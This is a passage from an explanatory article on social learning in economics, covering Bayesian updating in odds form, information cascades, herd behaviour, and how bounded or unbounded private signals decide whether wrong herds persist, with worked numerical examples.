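# Strategic experimentation and herding: how players learn from private signals and from each other's actions

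## The setting: an uncertain project, private evidence and visible choices

In economics, social learning means updating one's beliefs by watching other people. Research on herding examines people who copy each other's choices, while research on strategic experimentation examines people who must spend resources to learn something and would rather someone else did so first. Both can apply when two firms decide each quarter whether to fund a project of unknown quality, such as a new kind of battery. Each firm runs its own tests and keeps the results private, but sees whether the other has invested. If a firm's own tests look poor and its rival keeps investing, the firm has to guess why. The rival may have better results, or it may be investing only because it saw the first firm do so last year.

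The *state* is the unknown fact that decides whether investing pays. It is high if the project is good and low if it is bad, and the players cannot change it. A *private signal* is noisy evidence about the state that only one player sees, here a test result. The *action history* is the record of all past choices, which every player can see. The players are Bayesian, meaning that they revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Chamley (2020) points out in *Notes on Information and Coordination* that Bayesians can learn only about states they considered possible from the start. The theory therefore cannot account for a project that turns out to be good in some third way nobody thought of.

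In the simplest version, investing costs c each period, where c is between 0 and 1, and returns 1 if the state is high and nothing if it is low. Not investing yields 0. A firm that cares only about the current period therefore invests when it puts the probability of the high state above c. *Repeated Coordination with Private Learning* (Basu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) studies two firms with these costs and adds the condition that investment pays only if the other firm invests too. Players can make two mistakes. *Wrong investment* is investing when the state is low, which loses c each time. *Wrong stopping* is not investing when the state is high, which forgoes 1 − c but records no loss that would alert anyone. Players are in a *herd* if, from some point on, they all take the same action, whether right or wrong.

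The firms would not have to guess if they showed each other their test results. Basu and colleagues rule this out, as does most work on such games, and remark that their question would otherwise be trivial. Chamley suggests that people might watch each other rather than talk because they may express their information badly or lie. He also assumes that players do not see what others' investments earn, which is reasonable when returns arrive years after the investment.

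### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3, or 7/3. In odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × P(signal | high state) / P(signal | low state)

A test that is right with probability 0.7 gives a good result 70% of the time if the project is good and 30% of the time if it is bad. A good result therefore multiplies the odds that the project is good by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and a bad result divides them by 7/3.

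Suppose a firm starts from even odds and gets three good results and one bad. The odds become 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 49/9, about 5.4 to 1, and the probability of the high state is 49/58, or 0.845. If the bad result comes last, the firm's belief goes from 0.7 to 0.845 to 0.927 and back to 0.845. If it comes first, the belief goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.845. The order does not affect the final belief, and with signals like these only the surplus of good results over bad ones matters. Multiplying the odds this way requires the results to be independent given the state, so running the same contaminated sample through the machine four times yields only one signal.

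The firm's conclusion depends on the starting odds as well as the test results. If only one battery design in ten is good, the firm starts with odds of 1/9. The same four results, three good and one bad, raise the odds to 49/81, a probability of 0.377, so the project is still more likely to be bad than good.

Each player learns from its own signals and from other players' actions, so we distinguish three beliefs. The *private belief* is the probability of the high state given only one player's own signals, starting from even odds. For the firm with three good results and one bad, it is 0.845. The *public belief* is the probability given only the action history, as judged by an outsider who saw every choice but no test results. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) call it the social belief in their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. The *posterior belief* uses both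 sources, and players act on it. When each player moves only once, the posterior odds are the public odds times the private odds. If the rival's behaviour has pushed the public belief down to 0.3, or odds of 3/7, a firm with private odds of 49/9 has posterior odds of 7/3 and a posterior belief of 0.7. When players move repeatedly, the history also includes the firm's own past choices, which already reflect its tests. To avoid counting those tests twice, the firm must combine its private odds only with the information that the others' choices add.

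### Seeing test results and seeing only choices

If everyone could see everyone's signals, a large enough crowd would always learn whether the project is good. Wolitzky (2022), in *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior*, attributes this to the law of large numbers. If the project is good, about seventy of a hundred pooled tests come out good and thirty bad. That surplus of forty good results puts the odds that the project is good at around (7/3)^40, or several hundred trillion to one.

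Choices are coarser evidence than test results. Suppose the rival has run four tests and, with investment costing half of what a good project returns, invests only if good results outnumber bad ones. It then invests with probability 0.652 if the state is high (three or four good results) and with probability 0.084 if the state is low. An observer who sees it invest multiplies the odds by 0.652/0.084, about 7.8. Had the observer seen the results themselves, the multiplier would have been 5.4 for three good and one bad, and 29.6 for four good. The observer can't tell from the choice which of these results occurred, so it learns less than the rival knows, although its inference is correct on average.

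Sometimes a person's choice reveals none of his private information. In an example from Chamley, nine in ten of a town's cabs are yellow and the rest are red, and a witness to a night-time accident identifies colours correctly four times in five. If he thinks he saw a red cab, the odds on red are 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, so yellow is still more likely. A witness who knows this mix of cabs and reports the most likely colour will therefore report yellow whatever he saw. His listener learns nothing from him, or from a second witness who reasons the same way. When an investor's best choice is likewise the same whatever his signal, economists call this an information cascade.

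*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much choices convey when private evidence keeps coming. In its game, eight people each guess twenty times which of two equally likely states holds. After each guess, every player receives a new signal that is right 60% of the time. The figures are the chances of a correct guess for ideal Bayesian players who make their best guess in each round.

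| Round | Own signals only | Own signals and others' choices | Everyone's signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.90 | above 0.99 |

In round 2, the others' choices reveal nothing, because players made their first guesses before anyone had a signal. By round 20, watching the others closes about half the gap between working alone and pooling all signals. Adding more players helps surprisingly little. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) proves that when signals are normally distributed, a group of any size whose members see each other's choices but not each other's signals learns more slowly in the long run than four people who share their signals.

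### Why a belief settles, and where

A Bayesian's belief eventually settles down because it stays between 0 and 1 and its expected change from each new signal is zero. Suppose a firm believes with probability 0.7 that its project is good, and its next test gives the correct result with probability 0.7. The chance of a good result is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which would raise the belief to 49/58. The chance of a bad result is 0.42, which would lower it to 0.5. The expected belief after the test is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.7, the same as the current belief. If it were higher, the firm would have had grounds to raise its belief before running the test. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The expected change is zero only for someone who does not know whether the project is good. If the project is in fact good, the next test will raise the firm's belief on average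 from 0.7 to about 0.74.

By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale that stays between two limits, as a probability stays between 0 and 1, must converge. Chamley sketches a proof using a share that pays 1 if the state is high and nothing otherwise, and whose price always equals the current belief. A trader buys whenever the price falls below 0.4 and sells whenever it rises above 0.6, earning at least 0.2 on each round trip. Since nobody can predict price changes, the strategy cannot make money on average. The trader can lose at most the price of one last unsold share, which is under 0.4, so the expected number of round trips is at most 0.4/0.2 = 2, however long trading continues. The same argument works for every pair of prices, however close, so the belief cannot keep crossing any band and must converge.

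The public belief need not settle on the truth. When test results are public, it can settle only at 0 or 1, because at any belief in between the next result still shifts the odds by a factor of 7/3. When only choices are public, it can also settle in between, because choices there no longer reveal new information. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, found another kind of point where the belief can settle when players' tastes differ. At that point, players keep choosing differently from one another forever, and none of them can draw a decisive conclusion from the history.

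A Bayesian cannot become certain of something false. Among all the histories that lead to a belief of 0.99, the state is high in 99 out of 100, and the chance of error falls to zero as the belief approaches 1. Mistakes persist in this theory because learning stops before the players are certain. If the public belief settles at 9/58, about 0.155, and both firms drop the project, they abandon a good one roughly one time in six, and no further public evidence appears to correct them.

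### Patience and equilibrium

Firms that invest repeatedly also care about the future. The *discount factor* δ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies next period's payoff to get its value today. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 ten periods away is worth about 0.35 now. A player with δ near 1 is patient and may accept a loss today to learn something useful. A player with δ = 0 is myopic and takes whatever looks best this period, as the players of Harel and colleagues do. Each player follows a strategy, a rule that fixes what to do after every possible combination of signals and history. The strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* if no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium also affects what players can infer from one another, since a rival's investment is stronger evidence if that rival invests only when its own evidence is strong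 than if it always invests. A game may have several equilibria. In one equilibrium of the game of Basu and colleagues, neither firm ever invests, because investing alone is never profitable. This can happen even when each firm is quite sure the project is good.

### The question and the rival answers

Models differ on whether such players eventually learn the state and stop investing in a bad project. In the first herding models, a few early choices can lock everyone into the wrong action for good. Bikhchandani and colleagues credit Smith and Sørensen with showing that a wrong herd cannot last if some private signals are strong enough to overturn any history. In Basu and colleagues' model, two firms keep receiving private evidence whether or not they invest, so for any discount factor there is an equilibrium in which both end up choosing correctly. In bandit models, players learn only by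 paying to try the project, so each may leave the trying to the others. Where players can choose when to act, they may all wait for someone else to move, or all stay in until one player's exit prompts the rest to leave.

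## Why watching others can lock players into a wrong choice

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) shows how rational people can keep repeating a mistake indefinitely. In his example, a hundred people choose, one after another, between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially believes that A is better with probability 0.51. Each person also has a private signal, equally reliable for all, and sees where the earlier arrivals went. Suppose that 99 signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A arrives first. She goes to A. The next person infers her signal from her choice, finds that it cancels his own, and falls back on the initial 51%, so he goes to A too. Because he would have gone there with either signal, the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same problem he did. The same is true for everyone after that, so all hundred people eat at A,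 although their pooled signals would make it practically certain that B is better.

The draw in this example is very unlikely, but herding on the wrong choice is common. Suppose B is better and each signal is right 70% of the time. The first person's signal favours A 30% of the time, and that is enough to send everyone to A. The first two signals both favour B 49% of the time, which sends everyone to B. In the remaining 21% of cases, a signal for B and then one for A cancel, and the next person is in the same position as the first. The chance that everyone ends up at A is therefore 0.3/(1 − 0.21), or about 38%.

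### The binary model, player by player

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, analyze a case in which neither option is favored at the outset. Players take turns in a fixed order, each deciding once whether to invest. The payoffs are those of the simple investment game described earlier, with cost c = 1/2, and the two states are equally likely. Each player has one private test that is right with probability p, set here at 0.7.

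Player 1 has only her own test, so she invests if it is good and refuses if it is bad. Everyone can work out her result from her choice. If she invests, the public belief rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

Player 2 invests if his test is also good. If it is bad, his odds are 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, so he is indifferent and the model needs a rule for ties. Suppose for now that an indifferent player follows his own test. Then his choice also reveals his result.

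If players 1 and 2 have both invested, the public odds that the project is good are 49/9, a probability of 0.845. A good test would raise player 3's odds and a bad test would lower them only to 7/3, a probability of 0.7, so she invests whatever her test shows. She is in an information cascade, and her choice reveals nothing about her test. Player 4 therefore has the same public evidence, and his test is of the same quality, so he also invests regardless, as does everyone after him. By the same reasoning, if players 1 and 2 both refuse, nobody ever invests. If one invests and the other refuses, their tests cancel out and player 3 is in the same position as player 1 was.

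Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, describes the same process using a band of public beliefs from 1 − p to p. Inside the band, players act on their own tests, so their choices are informative. Everyone invests when the public belief is above the band, and nobody does when it is below. Here the band runs from 0.3 to 0.7. One investment raises the public belief to 0.7, and another raises it above the band. Because the band's width depends only on the strength of a single test, players stop using their own evidence as soon as the public evidence outweighs one test, long before the public evidence is reliable.

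### How often the cascade is wrong

Suppose the state is high, and take the players two at a time. Both tests in a pair are good with probability p², which starts a correct cascade. Both are bad with probability (1 − p)², which starts a wrong one. Otherwise the pair cancels and the next pair begins from even odds. The chance that the eventual cascade is correct is therefore

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

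At p = 0.7, players in the high state herd on the correct choice with probability 0.49/0.58, or 0.845. By symmetry, the probability is the same in the low state, so the chance of wrongly investing in the low state and the chance of wrongly stopping in the high state are both about 15%.

The tie rule matters. In the 1992 paper an indifferent player tosses a fair coin. Two investments in a row can then come from two good tests, or from one good test and a lucky toss. In the high state the probability of two investments is p² + p(1 − p)/2, and the probability of a split pair falls to p(1 − p). The chance of a correct cascade becomes

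p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

which is 0.753 at p = 0.7. The toss does damage because it sometimes hides player 2's result while still setting off a cascade. Both formulas are in circulation. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues used the coin in its first version and the follow-your-own-test rule in its revision, each with its matching formula.

| Accuracy of one test | Correct cascade if an indifferent player follows the test | Correct cascade if an indifferent player tosses a coin |
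|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.599 | 0.566 |
| 0.60 | 0.692 | 0.632 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.753 |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | 0.857 |
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.940 |

At p = 0.7, a player who ignores everyone else is right 70% of the time. Watching the actions of an unlimited number of predecessors raises this by five to fifteen percentage points, whereas seeing their test results would make her almost certain to be right. Cascades also start early. If indifferent players follow their own tests, an average of only 3.4 players act on private evidence before a cascade begins, and there is about a 1.3% chance that none has begun after ten players. Noisier tests delay cascades very little, because this average never exceeds four.

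### The cost that followers impose on others

When player 3 invests despite a bad test, she maximizes her own expected gain, which is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. But the players behind her can't learn what her test showed. Banerjee calls this the herd externality, and later writers call it the information externality. An externality is an effect on other people that the person choosing has no reason to take into account. The harm comes entirely from this lost information, since every player is rational and honest and earns the full return on her own decision.

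Because players' actions reveal so few of their tests, the order of the tests decides the outcome. Write h for a good test and ℓ for a bad one. If the first four players draw hhℓℓ, everyone invests, but if they draw ℓℓhh, nobody does. Both sequences contain two good and two bad tests, which together leave the odds even. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that tonsillectomy spread in this way. In England in 1938, some regions performed the operation at three times the national average rate and others at half of it, and the only explanation researchers could find was differing medical opinion. The pattern fits the model, though it would also arise if doctors had been trained by different teachers.

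Banerjee shows that a society can gain by stopping its first few members from seeing one another's choices. In the binary model with p = 0.7, if 21 players decide in isolation and then publish their choices, each follows her own test, and the majority is right with probability 0.974. The isolated players lose at most about 0.07 each in expected payoff compared with joining a cascade, and every later player gains at least 0.06, so the total gain exceeds the total loss once some two dozen more people have arrived. If the line is at least that long, everyone would agree to the arrangement before learning her place in it. For the same reason, the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues suggests that when a patient wants two doctors' opinions, the second doctor should not be told the first's.

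The order of expertise also matters. If player 1's test is right with probability 0.71 and everyone else's with probability 0.70, player 2 copies her whatever his own result, and everyone in the line is right with probability 0.71. If her test is right with probability 0.69, player 2 follows his own result instead. The players after him can then infer at least two test results from earlier choices, and late players are right with probability of about 0.80. Everyone from player 3 on is better off when player 1's test is slightly worse than the others'. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the juniors from simply following the eldest.

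### Many options, and a herd all the same

A yes-or-no decision reveals little of what a player knows, but herds can also form when players have infinitely many options. In the main model of Banerjee's paper, the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1. Exactly one of them pays a prize, and at the outset nobody knows which. Each person receives a signal with probability α. The signal is correct with probability β and otherwise points to a random number. Later players see a person's choice but not whether she had a signal.

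Banerjee picks his tie-breaking rules to make herding as unlikely as possible. A person with no signal and nobody to follow chooses 0, so that others can tell that she has no signal. Anyone indifferent between her own signal and someone else's choice follows her own signal. Anyone indifferent between several predecessors follows the one who chose the highest number.

Suppose the first person chooses 0.37, so she must have had a signal. If the second person has a signal for 0.81, it is as likely to be right as hers, and he chooses 0.81. If he has no signal, he copies 0.37. A third person who sees 0.37 chosen twice will copy it even if her own signal is for 0.52. The first person's signal is as likely to be right as her own, and the second person's choice adds a little support because he may have received the same signal as the first. From then on, a person chooses something other than 0.37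 only if her signal matches another option that an earlier person chose. Two wrong signals practically never coincide on a continuum, so a matching option must be right.

The right option therefore stays undiscovered if the first signal is wrong and someone without a signal arrives before anyone with a correct one. The first signal is wrong with probability 1 − β. Each later person has no signal with probability 1 − α, which starts the herd, or a wrong signal with probability α(1 − β), which prolongs the wait. The probability that nobody ever finds the right option, however large the population, is

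(1 − β)(1 − α) / (1 − α(1 − β)).

If half the people receive signals and one signal in five is right, this comes to 2/3. If they had all chosen without watching each other's choices, about a tenth of the population would have found the prize.

Having infinitely many options does not help in Banerjee's model because an option close to the right one pays nothing. A person with a signal for 0.52 who sees 0.37 chosen twice gains nothing by compromising at 0.40. She picks 0.37, as she would with almost any other signal, so later players cannot learn her signal from her choice. Banerjee contrasts this with a game in which people estimate an unknown number and lose more the further off they are. Each estimate then blends the earlier estimates with the person's own signal, so later players can work out that signal, and the estimates converge on the truth. Choices reveal signals in this way when a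 slightly different belief leads to a slightly different choice. Adding options without that property can do harm. In an example from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the state is 0 or 1, tests are right with probability 0.7, and players lose the squared distance between their choice and the state. If players can choose only 0 or 1, player 1 follows her test, at an expected loss of 0.3. If she can also choose 1/2, she does so whatever her test result, because the expected loss is only 0.25. Everyone after her does the same, so a cascade starts that reflects no one's test result. Late players then lose 0.25 each on average, against 0.155 with only the two extreme options.

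Competing firms often earn more by being first. Banerjee adds a larger prize for the first person to pick the right option and finds that people with signals then follow them for longer. They still join the crowd once enough others have made the same choice. If the first prize is only a little larger than the prize for followers, behavior doesn't change.

### Why a long-lived cascade breaks easily

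At p = 0.7, a cascade that a thousand players have joined still rests on a surplus of two good tests. The evidence behind a cascade does not grow with the crowd, unlike social pressure and the benefits of using what everyone else uses. If someone then publishes one bad test, as accurate as a private one, the public odds fall from 49/9 to 7/3. If the next player's own test is also bad, he is at even odds, follows his test, and refuses. Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if publishing one signal like those that players hold privately could make the next player's choice depend on his own signal again.

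The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues makes a stronger claim, that a public signal weaker than any private one can break a cascade. This depends on the assumption that indifferent players toss a coin. At p = 0.7, two investments then give odds of only 3.05 in favor of investing, because the second player may have invested on a coin toss. A bad public report that is right 57% of the time is therefore enough to make the next player use his own test. If indifferent players follow their own tests instead, the report must be as accurate as a private test.

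The fragility of cascades supports the theory, but it also makes lasting error less likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate the probability that a line of 1,000 players is in a correct cascade in the high state when tests are right 75% of the time and ties are broken by a coin toss. The probability is 0.81 if no extra tests are published, 0.86 if one is published per thousand players on average, and 0.98 if ten are. The researchers also prove that players eventually settle on the right action if there is always at least some fixed chance of new public evidence before each decision.

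Even a suspicion that the state has changed can end a cascade. In another of their examples, tests are right 90% of the time, and after player 100 there is a 10% chance that the state is drawn afresh, and so a 5% chance that it changes. A newcomer who has seen everyone invest puts the probability of the high state at 0.940. Allowing for a possible redraw lowers that to 0.896, and one bad test lowers it to 0.488, just below one half, so player 101 acts on his own test again. The probability that behaviour reverses is at least 0.0935, nearly twice the probability that the state has changed. They offer this as a theory of fads.

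The real cases fit the model only loosely. In one New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. This may be a wrong cascade collapsing, but the villagers had eaten the corn, while players in the model never learn how earlier investments turned out.

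### When public news makes players worse off

Once a cascade has begun, public news can only help, because players' choices no longer reveal their private signals and the news can't stop them from doing so. News that arrives before a cascade can do harm. Suppose that each private test is right with probability 0.7 and that, before player 1 moves, a laboratory publishes a test that is right with probability 0.71. Every player follows the published test even when her own disagrees, so each is right with probability 0.71. Without the announcement, if indifferent players followed their own tests, player 3 would be right with probability 0.784 and late players with probability 0.845. Any announcement with an accuracy between 0.7 and 0.845 hurts late players, while a more accurate one helps them.

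A much weaker public signal can also leave players worse off. In a numerical example, Bikhchandani and colleagues give each player a low, middle or high signal and set the cost of investing at 0.555. After a middle signal, the most common one, player 1 believes the probability of the high state is 0.56, so she invests. If she refuses, player 2 therefore knows that her signal was low. Now add a public signal that is right 51% of the time. If it is bad, player 1's belief after a middle signal is only 0.550, and she refuses. Player 2 can no longer tell whether her signal was low or middle. He loses more from this than he gains from the public signal, and his expected payoff falls from 0.0425 to 0.0311. Because the cost is set so close to player 1's belief, the example proves that harm is possible but not that it is common. Bikhchandani and colleagues nonetheless doubt that health authorities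 should rush to publish sketchy findings, such as early reports on the benefits of oat bran.

### Do two-valued signals drive the result?

Real evidence seldom comes as a bare yes or no, but cascades also arise when signals take more than two values. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove this for any finite number of signal values, none of them conclusive, assuming that higher signals are better news and that no possible return exactly equals the cost. If no cascade ever started, every choice would depend on the player's signal and reveal something about it. A finite set of values allows only a finite number of ways to divide signals into those that lead to investing and those that do not, so the information per choice could not shrink towards zero. By the law of large numbers, later players would become almost certain of the state. But even the strongest signal can outweigh only a limited amount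 of public evidence, so these players would ignore their signals, which is a cascade. The probability that a cascade eventually starts is therefore 1. That cascade may be wrong, because it may start long before players are almost certain of the state.

Richer signals delay herding. Suppose half the players run a rough test that is right 60% of the time and half run a thorough one that is right 90% of the time, and nobody can see which test anyone else ran. After one investment, the public odds that the project is good are 3 to 1. A bad result from a rough test would not stop player 2 from investing, but a bad result from a thorough test would, so his choice is still informative. The odds rise to 5.2 after two investments, 8.95 after three and 15.5 after four. A bad result from a thorough test divides the odds by 9, so from player 5 on, no test result can stop anyone from investing. The public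 belief is then 0.94, higher than in the two-valued model. But if the project is bad, the first four players still all invest about 4% of the time, and so does everyone after them.

In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a limit on how much such a line of players can learn, which they call the two-signal principle. A player's choice reveals information only while a single signal can still overturn the public evidence, and it adds at most one signal's worth. The public evidence can therefore never exceed two signals of the strongest kind. With thorough tests, this limit is odds of 81 to 1, so a cascade in this example always has at least a 1.2% chance of being wrong, however many players join it.

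Vives objects more broadly that players can settle permanently on a wrong action only when choices are discrete and signals are limited in strength. If either condition fails, they converge on the right action. He concludes that wrong herds are "not a robust phenomenon", but that slow learning is. The assumption of discrete choices can be defended. Banerjee observes that machines come in only a few sizes, and a regulator either licenses a drug or does not. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, add that herds can still occur when investors can vary the amount they invest, if they can also choose when to move. The limit on signal strength is harder to defend, since a firm's laboratory may occasionally produce a result so clear that it outweighs any number of rivals' choices.

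## Why strong private signals eventually correct a wrong herd

Smith and Sørensen worked out how strong private signals must be for players to escape a wrong herd. Signals are *bounded* if none can push a private belief arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. They are *unbounded* if some can push it arbitrarily close to 0 and others arbitrarily close to 1, even if such signals are rare. Suppose there are two states, finitely many actions, and players with the same tastes who each move once and see every earlier choice. With unbounded signals, the public belief converges to the truth with probability 1 (*asymptotic learning*), and from some point on everyone acts correctly. With bounded signals, players settle on a wrong action with positive probability, unless they start out in a cascade on the right one.

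### Two signal distributions compared

Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate the difference with signals that are numbers s between 0 and 1. As before, investing costs half of what a good project returns, and the two states are initially equally likely.

In the bounded example, the signal s has density 1/2 + s if the project is good and 3/2 − s if it is bad, so a higher s is better news. A player's private odds that the project is good are the ratio of the two densities, which makes the private belief 1/4 + s/2. This belief always lies between 1/4 and 3/4, so even the best signal gives odds of only 3 to 1. In the unbounded example, the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, so the private belief is s itself, and a signal of 0.999 makes a player 99.9% sure that the project is good.

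A player invests if the public odds times the private odds exceed 1. Suppose the project is bad, but player 1 draws a high number and invests, and the next players invest too.

| Investments in a row | Public odds, bounded | Chance that the next player refuses, bounded | Public odds, unbounded | Chance that the next player refuses, unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.344 | 3 | 0.438 |
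| 2 | 2.14 | 0.195 | 5 | 0.306 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.042 | 11 | 0.160 |
| 10 | 2.98 | 0.004 | 21 | 0.089 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 0.00004 | 41 | 0.047 |

In the bounded example, the public odds climb towards 3 without reaching it, and the chance of a refusal eventually shrinks by more than a third with each new investment. These chances have a finite sum, so there is a positive probability that nobody ever refuses. If the project is bad, the probability that every player invests is about 15%. Wrong herds can also form after early disagreement, and the overall chance of one is 1/4, because the public belief can settle only at 1/4 or 3/4 and either way the herd is wrong one time in four.

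In the unbounded example, each investment adds exactly 2 to the public odds. If the project is bad, then after n investments in a row the next player refuses with probability about 1/(n + 1). These probabilities also shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so someone is certain to refuse eventually. The chance that the first ten players all invest in a bad project is 3%, and for the first hundred it is 0.3%. If the project is good, there is a 64% chance that nobody ever refuses.

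A single refusal can undo a herd of any length. In the unbounded example, one refusal after ten investments lowers the public odds from 21 to 21/43, just under one half. Smith and Sørensen explain this with the overturning principle. The player who refused saw the same earlier actions as the next player and also had a private signal, yet preferred to refuse. Someone who knows only the history, including that refusal, must therefore also prefer to refuse.

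### Why the public belief cannot stall

The proof that players learn from unbounded signals starts from the fact that the public belief must converge. Suppose that in the unbounded example the belief settled at 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. A player would still refuse after any signal below 0.1, which happens 1% of the time if the project is good and 19% of the time if it is bad. An investment would raise the odds to 11 to 1, a belief of 0.917, and a refusal would cut them to 9 to 19, a belief of 0.32. Near 0.9, every choice would move the belief by at least a fixed amount, which contradicts the assumption that it settled there.

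The same argument shows that the public belief cannot settle anywhere strictly between 0 and 1. With unbounded signals, some signal can always change the player's action, and that signal is more likely in one state than in the other. If the belief settled at such a value, players' choices would therefore stay informative forever and would reveal the state. The belief must go to 0 or 1, and it goes to the truth because a Bayesian cannot become certain of something false.

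Players' choices also settle. If the project is good and the public belief converges to 1, only finitely many players refuse, because each refusal leaves the public odds at 1 or below. After the last refusal, everyone invests.

The argument requires that some signal can always change a player's action, so it fails when signals are bounded. In the bounded example, once the public odds reach 3, players invest whatever their signals, so their choices carry no information.

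Signals can also be strong in one direction only. Suppose a laboratory can sometimes prove almost conclusively that a battery works, but no test can show almost conclusively that it never will. Players who have wrongly stopped investing will eventually see someone invest after a near-conclusive result, but players who invest in a bad project may never stop. If tests can instead expose a fatal flaw but never come close to proving success, players will eventually stop investing in a bad project but may never return to a good one they have abandoned.

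### Herds without cascades

In the binary model, a herd and an information cascade start together. Smith and Sørensen distinguished the two. In the unbounded example, a correct herd forms with certainty, but no player is ever in a cascade, because each could have drawn a signal that would have changed her choice. The players in the herd happen not to draw such signals.

In the bounded example, players end up in a *limit cascade*. The public belief approaches but never reaches a point at which private signals no longer matter, and the chance of a contrary choice falls so fast that contrary choices eventually stop. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a limit cascade looks essentially the same from outside as a true cascade, since in both society may take the wrong action forever. Either kind can occur when signals are bounded and on a continuous scale.

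Smith and Sørensen also include some players who ignore the evidence. Suppose 5% of players always refuse, 5% always invest, and the rest behave as before with unbounded signals. If the public odds are 21, a refusal now lowers them only to about 8.4, because it may have come from someone who always refuses. Correction takes more refusals than before, but the public belief still converges to the truth.

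### When tastes differ

Unbounded signals do not guarantee learning if players want opposite things. In Smith and Sørensen's example, 70% of the drivers on a Texas highway are going to Houston and 30% to Dallas. Houston drivers should take the high road in the high state and the low road in the low state, while Dallas drivers should do the opposite. Nobody can see another car's destination.

Suppose private signals are distributed as in the unbounded example, and a wrong turn is equally bad for a Houston driver in both states, but 21 times as bad for a Dallas driver in the high state as in the low state. If the public belief in the high state is 0.1, a Houston driver takes the high road only if her private belief is above 0.9, and a Dallas driver takes it only if his is below 0.3. In the high state, 19% of Houston drivers and 9% of Dallas drivers take the high road, which is 16% of all traffic.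 In the low state, 1% and 51% do, which is also 16%. The next driver therefore learns nothing from the cars ahead, even though all of those drivers used their private signals.

Smith and Sørensen call this *confounded learning*. They show that a public belief that comes close enough to such a point can converge to it, so the belief need not start there. Confounded learning requires some players to have directly opposed preferences, so it does not arise among firms that all gain from a good project and lose from a bad one. With unbounded signals and more than two actions, it occurs only for special combinations of payoffs and signals.

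### Learning from bounded signals

Players with bounded signals can still learn if slightly different beliefs lead to slightly different choices, as in the estimation game that Banerjee describes. Bikhchandani and colleagues credit Ali with proving in 2018 that such *responsive* actions are enough for learning, whatever the distribution of private signals. For example, a firm's actions are responsive if it can invest any amount from 0 to 1 and its loss is the squared difference between its investment and the ideal amount, which is 1 for a good project and 0 for a bad one.

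Wrong herds can return when firms cannot choose every level of investment. In a variant from the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, nobody can invest more than 3/4. Suppose private tests are right 70% of the time. Once good tests outnumber bad ones by three, every firm invests 3/4 whatever its own test shows, so later firms learn nothing from these choices. If the project is bad, firms get stuck at 3/4 with probability (3/7)³, or about 8%. If it is good, they always end up at 3/4, which is the best they can do. In *Herding with Multiple States*, Chen (2026) instead requires firms to invest either nothing or at least 1/2. With the same tests, every firm invests nothing once bad results outnumber good ones by three. Firms therefore permanently stop investing in a good project about 8% of the time, and they always end up investing nothing in a bad one.

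Players also learn from bounded signals if some of them never see the history. Suppose every tenth player decides using only their private signal, and everyone knows which players these are. Their choices keep adding independent evidence, so the other players eventually act correctly. The isolated players keep making mistakes at the same rate.

If strong signals are common enough, however, isolating early players from each other's actions does harm. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026) compares small groups that differ in who sees whom. With three players, signals that are right 90% of the time and a rule that indifferent players refuse to invest, player 3 is right with probability 0.972 if player 2 cannot see player 1's action, and 0.936 if he can. The paper then adds a chance that a player's signal reveals the state with certainty. As that chance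 rises, the best number of isolated players at the front of the line falls, until it is best for everyone to see all earlier actions. A refusal after a long run of investments proves that the player had a strong signal only if he saw the run. When ordinary signals are less accurate, it becomes best to stop isolating players at a lower chance of a revealing signal.

### When signals are copies of one another

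The argument that endless informative choices reveal the state assumes that signals are independent. Investors often read the same newsletters, so a second good report may only repeat the first. In *Social Learning with Correlated Information*, Awaya and Krishna (2026) study two-valued signals where each player's signal copies the previous player's with a fixed probability and is otherwise a fresh draw. In this model, a herd always forms, and it is sometimes wrong.

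As the share of copied tests grows, the chance of a wrong herd can rise, fall, and rise again. Suppose players start with a belief of 0.6 that the project is good, and tests are right 70% of the time. The herd is wrong with probability 0.22 if no test is a copy, 0.25 if just under a third are copies, 0.22 again if just over a third are, and 0.30 if everyone has the same test.

Wrong herds become less likely when tests may be copies, because a result that disagrees with the last one must be a fresh draw and deserves full weight, while one that agrees may be a copy. With independent tests, two refusals make the third player refuse even if her own test is good. Once more than a third of tests are copies, two refusals are too weak as evidence to outweigh her good test, so she acts on it, and her choice informs everyone after her. If nine tests in ten are copies, a player ignores a good test only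 after eleven refusals in a row. Awaya and Krishna note that someone who breaks with ten predecessors may therefore be rational.

### More than two states

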